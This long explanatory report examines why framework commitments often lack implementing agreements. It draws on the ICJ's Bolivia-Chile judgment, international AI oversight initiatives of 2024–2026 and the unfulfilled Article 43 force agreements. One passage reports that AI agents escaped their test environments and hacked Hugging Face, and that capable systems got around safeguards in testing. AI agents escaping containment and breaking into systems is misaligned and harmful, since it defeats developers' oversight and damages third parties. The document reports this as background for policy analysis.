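# Why framework commitments for international AI oversight may never get implementing agreements

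## What a framework commitment is and why states leave details for later

Some governments want a United Nations framework convention on artificial intelligence (AI), a general treaty whose details would come in later agreements. Singapore's foreign minister told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore the idea (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

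A framework commitment is a general promise, made in a treaty or a joint statement, that leaves out the working details. States negotiate those details (who inspects, at what threshold, who pays, who votes) afterwards in an implementing agreement, which may be a special agreement, a protocol, an annex or a rulebook. Diplomats have worked this way for decades. Sometimes states conclude the implementing agreement within two years, and sometimes they never do, so the promise remains but the means of carrying it out are never agreed.

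### The two-step method

The best-known version is the framework convention. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas's study of what such a convention could do for AI, describes it as a treaty, usually open to most or all states, that starts a two-step regulatory process.

The first step produces the parent treaty, which normally has three kinds of clause. One kind sets the aims. Another sets broad duties, such as taking "measures" or developing policies towards those aims. These duties are vague, but they bind the parties from the day the treaty enters into force. The third kind creates permanent bodies, usually a conference of the parties (COP), where the member states meet, and a secretariat, which handles administration.

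A protocol comes after the parent convention and is a treaty in its own right, with its own ratifications. In most cases only states that have joined the convention may join a protocol, but a state can ratify the convention and attend every COP without joining any protocol.

Villalobos and Maas contrast this with the "piecemeal approach", in which states regulate one isolated problem in one treaty and don't provide for later agreements. Many treaties fall between the two. The drafters of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste wrote detailed rules on moving waste across borders, where states agreed, but left liability for damage to a protocol.

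The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has no special rules for framework conventions, which came into use later. So the general law of treaties doesn't require states to follow a framework convention with implementing agreements. Any duty to do so must come from the text of the particular treaty.

### Four ways of leaving the details out

People use "framework" loosely, for at least four arrangements, and the differences show up when the details never come.

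A framework convention with optional protocols stays in force even if no protocol is ever agreed. The UN climate convention of 1992 would have remained a working treaty without one, and no party would have broken it merely because protocol talks had failed.

Other treaties oblige their parties to conclude the later agreement. In Article 43 of the UN Charter, members promised to provide the Security Council with armed forces on terms that special agreements would set. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 likewise requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state that never concludes its agreement has not done something it promised to do. The main promise also cannot take effect without the agreement, since no state can supply an unspecified number of troops.

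An unfinished annex can hold up the whole treaty. The World Health Organization's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025 without its annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, and they decided that the treaty could not open for signature until the annex was adopted. This gives governments that want the treaty a strong reason to finish the annex, but it also gives any government that dislikes the treaty an easy way to stop it.

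Other commitments are political statements with no legal force, such as summit declarations and joint communiqués. Governments often choose this form on purpose. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, a study for the International Law Commission (the UN body of jurists that develops and codifies international law), recorded the views of some 50 delegations. Most remarked on the growing number of such texts, and several governments insisted that flexibility and informality were the whole purpose of these texts. The declaration on frontier AI that over 20 countries and the European Union signed in New York in September 2026 seems to be a statement of this kind, because its signatories call for binding oversight in a text that is not itself binding.

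A document is legally binding if the parties meant to bind themselves, regardless of its title. The Vienna Convention counts a written agreement between states as a treaty "whatever its particular designation". The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has accepted that a joint communiqué or even signed minutes can be a legally binding agreement.

### What "shall negotiate" binds a state to

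At independence Bolivia had more than 400 kilometres of Pacific coast. Chile occupied it in a war that began in 1879, and a 1904 peace treaty confirmed the loss. Over the following century Chilean officials said from time to time that they were willing to talk about giving Bolivia a way back to the sea. In 2013 Bolivia went to the ICJ and argued that these statements had created a legal duty to negotiate an agreement granting it "fully sovereign access".

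The ICJ's judgment in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) explains what an agreement to agree requires. States are free to negotiate or to walk away unless they have agreed to negotiate, in which case they must enter talks and pursue them in good faith. The talks must be meaningful, so neither side may insist on its own position without considering any change. Each side must also pay reasonable regard to the other's interests. As the Court had said in earlier cases, an obligation to negotiate does not normally imply an obligation to reach an agreement.

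Parties can write a stronger clause that obliges them to reach a particular outcome. The Court's example was Article VI of the NPT, on nuclear disarmament, which it had described in a 1996 advisory opinion as an "obligation to achieve a precise result". Taking part in negotiations is not enough to satisfy such a clause. But the result still depends on the consent of other states, and a court that finds a breach cannot enforce a treaty that does not exist. The stronger wording has not been enough to produce a disarmament treaty among the parties to the NPT.

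None of this helps a state that cannot show a duty in the first place, and Bolivia could not. The terms, the subject-matter and the conditions of the negotiations must show that the parties intended to bind themselves. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018) sets out why each document fell short:

| Document | What it contained | Why it created no duty |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of a 1920 meeting | Chilean willingness to seek a sea outlet for Bolivia | Bolivia's own minister put on record that the declarations created no rights or obligations |
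| Diplomatic notes of 1950 | A Bolivian proposal for talks and a Chilean reply | The two notes differed in wording and in position |
| Charaña Declaration of 1975 | A promise by both presidents to continue the dialogue and search for "formulas" | The presidents did not specifically mention sovereign access |
| 13-Point Agenda of 2006 | An item headed "maritime issue" | Listing a topic does not oblige anyone to negotiate it |
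| Eleven resolutions of the Organization of American States | Recommendations that the two countries negotiate | Such resolutions do not bind in themselves |

Bolivia's fallback argument was that the documents had a decisive effect when taken together. The Court answered that if no single act had created an obligation, the acts together could not create one either. It rejected the claim that Chile had raised legitimate expectations because it found no such doctrine in general international law. Bolivia also failed to show that it had changed its position to its detriment in reliance on Chile's words. The Court ruled against Bolivia by twelve votes to three.

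Judge Robinson, one of the three dissenters, accepted that a binding commitment depends on the intention to be bound, but he read the evidence differently. He considered a Chilean memorandum of 1961 and Bolivia's reply of 1962 to be a treaty because they were formal, named a clear object and recorded agreement that compensation would not be territorial. The disagreement is a warning about drafting, because fifteen judges applied the same test to the same documents and reached opposite conclusions.

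The talks of 1975 to 1978 suggest that a genuine duty to negotiate might have added little. Chile offered to consider ceding a strip of land north of the port of Arica in return for an equal area of Bolivian territory. Bolivia accepted this as a basis for talks, then asked to drop the exchange. Peru, whose agreement Chile needed under a protocol of 1929, proposed an area under the shared sovereignty of all three countries and held to that proposal. Bolivia broke off diplomatic relations in March 1978, complaining of Chile's inflexibility. Bad faith would be hard to prove on that record, because a state can attend talks, make counter-proposals and object for years without breaking a promise to negotiate.

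### Why states defer, and whether they should

Although implementing agreements may never follow, governments keep making framework commitments, partly because they are faster to negotiate. Negotiators can finish a text on principles while they are still far apart on inspections and money, which gives them something to sign while public attention lasts.

Leaving details for later also widens membership. General duties are easy to accept, so more states accept them and gain a place in the body that will write the rules. Villalobos and Maas draw on the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argues that a standing forum limits a state's ability to pick its negotiating partners issue by issue. A government outside the leading group may value its guaranteed seat more than anything in the first text.

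Scientific uncertainty is a more defensible reason to wait. Villalobos and Maas cite the Collingridge dilemma, named for David Collingridge's work on technology in the 1980s. A technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to control by the time they are clear. They see this as a reason to leave specific rules to later protocols, particularly since states find it so difficult to amend a large treaty. But the dilemma is also a reason not to wait, because control becomes harder while states gather knowledge, and a protocol that arrives after the technology has settled is much less useful.

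The last reason, which governments seldom state openly, is that general wording can hide a disagreement. Two states that want opposite things from "appropriate oversight" can both sign it, and each can tell its parliament that it won. Villalobos and Maas describe this more favorably, as a way to bridge political divides with vague but shared duties. They suggest that without one broad treaty, the world could end up with two rival AI treaties, one for the United States and its allies and another for countries that feel excluded by the first.

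They acknowledge the drawbacks. Some governments will go beyond the minimum in the parent treaty, but others will treat that minimum as all they need to do. Some will ratify the vague convention and refuse the protocols that give it content. The convention may also make regulation look comprehensive when it isn't, and take the place of something better. Most framework conventions have weak implementation mechanisms or none. Villalobos and Maas contrast these conventions with treaties on weapons of mass destruction, which tend to be more specific and more robust. That contrast holds for the NPT's inspections but not for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system.

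The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück argues that needing a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate, so the protocols that follow will be slow and difficult too. If she is right, slow protocols are weaker evidence against the two-step method of agreeing a convention first and protocols later than critics think. States may use this method for their hardest problems, and a single detailed treaty on the same subject might have failed outright. Counting delays cannot show whether the method or the difficulty of the topic caused them.

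Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid. States would write specific duties into the parent treaty wherever they already agree and keep general language for the rest. Basic verification would start at once, and the COP could develop it without a new protocol. Access to markets or to the benefits of AI would depend on compliance. The treaty would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates.

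This last idea is weaker than it looks. Under the ICJ's account, such a clause only requires talks, so the parties could hold every meeting on the list without producing a protocol. The verification proposal seems more promising because it removes the second ratification, when a reluctant state can most easily drop out. But states would have to agree on some verification at the start, and they often choose a framework because they haven't agreed on any.

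### How a promise can end

Villalobos and Maas measure the time between a parent treaty's entry into force and its protocol's. By that measure, the Kyoto Protocol on climate took eleven years and the Paris Agreement twenty-two. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety took ten years and the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources twenty-one. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took four months.

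The Montreal figure makes the process look faster than it was, because the ozone convention took three and a half years to enter into force and governments negotiated the protocol in the meantime. The time Kyoto took also depends on which dates are used. States adopted it in 1997, about five years after the climate convention, and then waited more than seven years for enough ratifications. A fairer measure runs from the date when states conclude the framework commitment to the date when the implementing agreement enters into force, which is just under four years for Montreal and nearly thirteen for Kyoto.

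A promise counts as *implemented* when the agreement it called for enters into force within five years, and as *implemented late* when the agreement enters into force after that. Any cutoff is arbitrary, but five years leaves time for a round of bargaining and a round of ratification. A promise is *replaced by a substitute* when the agreement never comes and some other instrument or practice serves part of its purpose. For example, UN peacekeeping, which borrows troops from governments for each mission, partly substitutes for the forces Article 43 called for.

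A promise is *permanently deferred* when states never conclude the agreement it calls for and no existing process is likely to produce one. The signs are that there is no negotiating mandate, no draft under discussion and no scheduled meeting. These signs can be misleading. A 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests came into operation only through a protocol concluded in 1990, and an observer in 1985 would have had good reason to think that protocol would never be concluded.

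A treaty can contain several promises, each with its own outcome. For example, the NPT's parties concluded inspection agreements but never a disarmament treaty. If governments are still negotiating under an active mandate, the promise has no outcome yet, even if agreement looks unlikely.

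## What governments have agreed or proposed on AI oversight, and what they left open

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to identify shared risk thresholds, the points at which an advanced AI model would pose severe risks unless someone acted to reduce them. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China attended but did not sign. The signatories created no body to negotiate the thresholds and set no consequence for missing the target date.

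The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds. Its closing statement dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Companies partly filled the gap. Sixteen of them had signed the Frontier Safety Commitments in Seoul, under which each would publish its own thresholds for intolerable risk before the Paris summit, and several of the largest did. These are a fairly weak substitute for the shared thresholds the ministers promised, because each company wrote its own and can change them when it likes.

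Governments made much the same promise again on 9 November 2026, also in Paris. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They committed to a "common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models" (the most capable models) but gave no date for it.

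The declaration's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for shared material, so anyone can check in a year whether the repository exists. The commitment on safety standards is less specific. Signatories must comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so its content depends on what each country's authority has done. Where an authority has neither set nor recognized a standard, signatories have nothing to comply with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta were not on the first list of signatories, which remains open. Neither the United States nor China signed.

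### The treaties

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organization separate from the European Union, produced the only multilateral treaty devoted to AI that places general duties on its parties. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. States outside the Council may join, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day.

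The parties promise to ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has harmed, and set up some form of national oversight. Each party can either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks they pose by other measures. The treaty excludes national defense, does not require parties to apply it to national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. It would therefore do little to constrain a laboratory training a very large model before release.

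Despite its name, the convention doesn't follow the two-step method closely, because it does not oblige the parties to write any protocols. It leaves the details to domestic law, and each party reports within two years of joining on what it has done. This avoids the second negotiation, which often stalls, but it also lets parties comply in very different ways, with no international inspector to compare them.

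The convention enters into force about three months after five governments ratify it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. A year after the signing in Vilnius, it was still not in force. No single government can hold it up, but the risk is that each waits for others to ratify first, and that those that signed only for the ceremony never submit it to their parliaments.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. A founding agreement can create a body and settle its membership but leave the rules for AI until later. The organization's members had not yet agreed on those rules when it began. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping was still calling for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects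 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Governments outside the organization can't veto its work, but its rules won't bind them, which matters if the United States stays out.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so an understanding between those two governments could matter more than signatures from many other countries. During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

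The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of their agreement. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), gives the purpose of the dialogue as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and says the next exchange is due by November 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same purpose and month. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's English report used "artificial intelligence". The title of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), allows for both firm outcomes and looser ones.

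Exchanging views is about the lightest duty a state can accept, because a government can fulfill it just by attending. Even so, after American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, the Biden administration left office without a second round.

The incident channel promises more, but the two sides have yet to settle how it will work. The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to notify the other about. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, which would at least have provided a starting definition.

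Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, a useful comparison because the hotline agreement specified how the line would work. The memorandum that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1963 had an annex setting out the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, the backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. The line was working about ten weeks later. The two governments never defined the "time of emergency" in which they would use it, so a hotline can work without a defined trigger. They did need an agreed line with people at both ends, however, and the September 2026 announcement had no comparable annex.

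Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards reported an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three different ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, which governments have also argued over for years in separate UN talks on autonomous weapons. The other two would cover only large operations, and a commander who approved a campaign in the morning might satisfy them for everything AI systems did that afternoon.

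The Chinese account was vaguer. China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but as EconoTimes noted, it described no specific safety mechanism. According to Xinhua's official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had yet explained how the understanding would work.

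In November 2024, Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, reached a similar understanding with Xi in Lima. They affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers a wider subject but has no more provision for carrying it out than the Lima statement. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the Shenzhen understanding, but in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

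Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, the group of large economies. Their unfinished business there is mostly about tariffs.

### The call for an international body

In September 2026, Norway, Finland and other countries called for an institution to oversee frontier AI across borders. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) when Finland published it on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number had reached 21 when the Dutch government published the call a day later. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not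 signed.

The signatories referred to recent cases in which capable AI systems had got around safeguards in testing and broken into real systems. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the episode just as the General Assembly opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

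They made three requests, each to a different audience:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

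Garekar described the text as a call for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in it. "Mandatory" appears once, in the request to companies, although only a government can make testing mandatory for an unwilling company. The signatories ask UN members to explore an institution, which is weaker than a promise to negotiate one, let alone create one. Under the test the ICJ applied to Bolivia's claim, the text would create no duty to negotiate.

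Still, the signatories were fairly clear that they wanted a body to set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. "Enable verification" could mean that the body would have its own inspectors, or that it would only help governments check their own companies. The thresholds are the ones that the Seoul ministers promised in 2024 to identify, so the proposed body depends on a promise that nobody has kept. The signatories set no deadline and scheduled no follow-up meeting.

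Singapore also signed the call. It has suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which would go further than the call but has no draft yet. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan said the convention would include rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. The minister added that any lasting arrangement must give every state a real stake, including those without advanced models.

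Balakrishnan suggested that a new institution might also be needed, citing the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. Both set common technical standards, the function Balakrishnan mentioned, but the IAEA also inspects nuclear plants, while the ITU has no comparable inspectors. A convention that borrowed from both could leave the hardest question, whether anyone may inspect a data center, for a later protocol. Balakrishnan also thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake.

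Turkey's President Recep Tayyip Erdogan also called for a common international legal framework that week. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Neither proposal came with a negotiating mandate.

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies: an Independent International Scientific Panel, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet to talk. Neither can make rules, and both cover only non-military AI.

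### The opposition in its own words

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that Washington "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI. Xinhua reported that he planned to "encourage it, not rein it in" while watching the technology closely. The next day the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, convened by France. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan also quotes Kratsios as saying that the United States is "committed to diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence".

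These statements are consistent. The administration will exchange views and set up a channel with China, but it won't accept an institution with authority over American companies. Vague wording in a framework convention usually reassures reluctant governments, but it is unlikely to reassure Kratsios, whose objection to "drift" is an objection to the rules that are meant to follow. Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen, where he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI but also spoke of harmful elements that need careful management.

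The United States has a reasonable argument for its refusal. Rules that slow careful developers may do little about reckless ones, and a body in which every state has a vote could serve governments that mainly want to weaken American companies. But the same objections would apply to most arms-control and safety bodies, several of which the United States helped create. Apart from the need to stay ahead, the administration has not publicly explained why AI should be different.

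China's position is almost the reverse. The Center on International Cooperation wrote that the two powers "answered from opposite positions" at the Security Council. China favors shared international rules and has founded an organization to discuss them. But it has not signed the September call, and no Chinese company is on the first list of signatories to the Paris declaration. China's support for an international body therefore does not yet extend to this one, or to foreign inspection of Chinese laboratories.

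On 25 November, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The vote showed that countries do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of oversight. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes the draft as affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. The draft also addressed support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

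The United States said the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the text lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft. Yet Norway, Canada, Australia, Ireland and the European Commission had all endorsed the call for international oversight two months earlier.

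So states may have voted against this draft because of Russia's authorship or the timing, not because they opposed an AI institution. Supporters also had differing concerns. Mexico voted in favor but asked states to respect the mandates of the two existing bodies, and Cuba wanted developing countries to have a say in the rules. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next Global Dialogue. The draft now goes to the full Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are not binding. The 79 votes in favor were a majority of those cast for or against, which is all the rules require, but they came from well under half of the 183 states that took part. A treaty that began with that coalition would lack the United States and most of its allies.

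Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that Britain wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its coming presidency of the G20, which follows the American one. Britain had not signed the September call, so Washington may find it easier to talk to. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it cannot make binding law, it normally works by consensus, and the current American presidency has asked it to leave AI alone. Burnham has not said what the agreement would contain.

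### Two drafts from outside government

Research groups have described how an agreement might work in more detail than governments have. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. The convention would commit states to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. States would then add protocols on particular problems.

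As is usual with framework conventions, CIGI's design would let governments agree on the aims quickly but leave the duties that would restrain developers to the protocols. A state with a large AI industry could help write those protocols and then decline to ratify them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a very different draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took about twenty times that many by outside estimates, so the limit would rule out new models on the scale of today's leading ones. States would also have to place large groups of AI chips under monitoring.

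MIRI proposes setting computation thresholds in the agreement from the start and letting a technical secretariat update them. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold would soon be too high. Governments would not have to take each revision back to their parliaments, and no single government could delay one by failing to ratify it.

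States sometimes let a shared institution change the rules that bind them. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties, and the European Commission can change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. But EU members had already spent decades sharing law-making powers. MIRI's draft agreement would ask the United States and China to give officials of a new body a similar power over an industry they both prize, and MIRI's researchers concede that the political will does not exist. The draft leaves fewer gaps than any other agreement or proposal in this section, but no government has adopted it.

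A reluctant state could sign CIGI's convention now and refuse its protocols later, but it would have to refuse MIRI's design at the start. Either refusal could leave the state's companies unregulated, though CIGI's convention would at least provide a standing forum in which to try again.

| Instrument | What states left for later | Deadline | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Shared risk thresholds | February 2025, missed | Any signatory, by not taking part |
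| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Most detail, left to each party's own law | None for ratification; reports due within two years of joining | No single state; needs five ratifications, three by members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Common rules and standards | Whenever members adopt them | Outsiders cannot, but can stay out |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Definition of an incident, duties to notify | Next dialogue by November 2026; none for the channel's rules | Either government |
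| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | The wording itself, the meaning of human involvement, any means of checking | None | Either government |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Common evaluation framework, public repository | None for the framework | Any signatory, for its own part |
| Call by 21 countries and the Commission, September 2026 | The institution, its powers, capability thresholds | None | In practice, the United States or China |
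| Singapore's UN framework convention | Everything, including a mandate to negotiate | None | No state formally at the outset; large AI powers by staying out |
| Britain's G20 agreement | Everything | Britain's G20 presidency | Any G20 member, where the group keeps to consensus |
| CIGI's framework convention (think-tank draft) | Specific duties, left to protocols | No government has taken it up | Each state, by refusing a protocol |
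| MIRI's agreement (research-group draft) | Little; a secretariat updates the rules | No government has taken it up | The United States or China, by not joining |

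## Article 43 of the UN Charter: forces promised in 1945 and never supplied by agreement

Fifty governments signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. They gave the Security Council the power to use armed force against an aggressor, but no troops. Under Article 43, members would lend the Council parts of their own armies, navies and air forces on terms set by later agreements. No government has concluded such an agreement. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an entry in the organization's record of its own practice, lists a single attempt to plan for such agreements, by a committee of military officers in 1946 and 1947.

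### What members promised

In the first paragraph of Article 43, all members "undertake to make available to the Security Council" armed forces, assistance and facilities, including rights of passage, when the Council calls for them and in accordance with "a special agreement or agreements". The second paragraph requires those agreements to settle the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and general location, and the facilities that members will provide. Under the third, the Council initiates the agreements and negotiates them "as soon as possible" with single members or groups, and each signatory ratifies them under its own constitution.

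Article 43 is more specific than most framework commitments. Members promised to supply forces, not just to negotiate, and the Security Council was responsible for starting the negotiations. But the article lacks three things that could have kept the process moving. It sets no deadline, requiring only that agreements be negotiated "as soon as possible". It has no default, such as a quota of troops that each member would owe until an agreement replaced it, and no model text for governments to sign or amend.

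Article 47 created a Military Staff Committee to advise the Council and direct the strategy of its forces. It consisted of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members (China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States) or their representatives. The article also deferred questions of command, which "shall be worked out subsequently".

Until the agreements came into force, Article 106 of the Charter required the five powers to consult one another, and other members where necessary, about joint action on the UN's behalf. This could work only when the five already agreed, and it gave them nothing they didn't already have. In 1950 the General Assembly rejected a draft resolution recommending the use of Article 106.

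The Council's voting rule had the most influence on what followed. Any substantive decision needed seven of the eleven votes the Council then had, including those of all five permanent members. The Council was a party to every special agreement, so it could not sign one, even with a small country offering a single battalion, unless all five consented. Each of the five also had to ratify any agreement covering its own troops.

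### Agreement on 25 articles out of 41

The Council gave the Military Staff Committee its first task on 16 February 1946, to study Article 43 from a military point of view. The officers decided to settle general principles first and wait for the Council to approve them before going further. They set up one sub-committee to draft the principles and another to write the standard agreement that the Charter lacked. A year later, after the General Assembly had urged more speed, the Council asked for the principles by 30 April 1947, and the committee met the deadline.

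The committee's report had 41 articles. The five delegations agreed on 25 of them but not the other 16, according to the United Nations' *The Security Council*, a chapter of the organization's 1946–47 yearbook. They agreed that the force would consist of ordinary national units, drawn from each member's best troops, and that nobody should press a state to enlarge its army to contribute. States without suitable troops could offer facilities instead. National commanders would lead their own contingents under the committee's strategic direction. The Council provisionally adopted the 25 agreed articles between 18 and 30 June.

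The number of agreed articles overstated the progress made, because the 16 disputed ones covered most of what Article 43 required the agreements to settle. They dealt with the size of the force, how much each of the five powers would contribute, where troops would be stationed, which bases they could use and the deadline for their withdrawal. The committee did not address who would pay.

On 25 June the Council asked how large the force should be. The answers arrived on 30 June. *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State*, a Harvard Crimson news roundup published that day, gives the figures for the whole force, not each country's share.

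| | United States | Britain, with China agreeing | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 3,800 | 1,200 | 1,275 |
| Ground divisions | 20 | 8 to 12 | 16 |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Cruisers | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 | 18 to 24 |
| Submarines | 90 | 12 | 12 |

Every delegation stressed that its figures did not commit its government. The Soviet officers gave no figures that day, because they held that the Council had to agree on principles before discussing numbers. By the end of July they had submitted an estimate of about 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft, with no battleships or carriers.

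Although the Americans proposed by far the largest force, they did not plan to supply much of its infantry. Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway, the US Army's representative on the committee, explained the plan in a secret memorandum to Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff. *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces* (Ridgway, 1947) recommended a corps of two divisions, or 50,000 to 60,000 soldiers. Five contributions of that size would have made up only half of the total the Americans proposed. Ridgway saw an advantage in a small American contingent because once the Council had called on it, the United States could not use it elsewhere, even if its own interests required that.

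The Council turned to the disputed articles, failed to agree on the shares of the five powers, and stopped on 15 July 1947 without reaching the rest. The Military Staff Committee continued for another year. One of its sub-committees tried to reconcile the five estimates and reported in December, and the committee spent the first half of 1948 on that report. In *Letter Dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman* (Vasiliev, 1948), the committee's Soviet chairman told the Council that the committee could make no more progress until the Council had settled the principles.

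The Council had left those principles unsettled a year earlier because its permanent members disagreed about them. The officers on the committee answered to the same five governments, so neither body could break the deadlock. The committee made this worse by requiring agreement on its principles before any other work could proceed. Article 43 allowed the Council to sign agreements with one willing member at a time, but the Council never tried to do so.

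### What the five powers were arguing about

A dispute over the word "comparable" ended the Council's discussion. The Soviet Union wanted the five powers to contribute forces equal in strength and composition, with exceptions only by special decision of the Council. The other four wanted contributions of comparable overall size, whose mix of land, sea and air forces could "differ widely". The Soviet delegation objected that some states would then provide mainly air forces and others mainly ground troops, giving some an advantage. The Americans replied that equal contributions would limit every part of the force to what its weakest contributor could match. China had no aircraft carriers, so with equal contributions none of the five could have offered any.

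Both objections were sound. The United States and Britain had the carriers, transports and long-range bombers, while the Soviet Union's strength was its army. Under the "comparable" rule, the two Western powers would have supplied the ships and aircraft that determine where a force can go and how soon, and Soviet infantry might have had to wait for Western ships. Hill, in *The Military Staff Committee*, a short history of the body, explains the Soviet demand mainly by the equipment the country lacked. Moscow also would accept two other articles, on the total size of the force, only if it won this one.

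The delegations divided along similar lines over bases. The United States, Britain and China wanted every special agreement to include a general guarantee that the Council's forces could use a member's available bases. France wanted each agreement to list particular bases. The Soviet delegation did not want the agreements to mention bases and pointed out that Article 43 refers only to "facilities". The countries with large navies and air forces would have gained most from a general guarantee.

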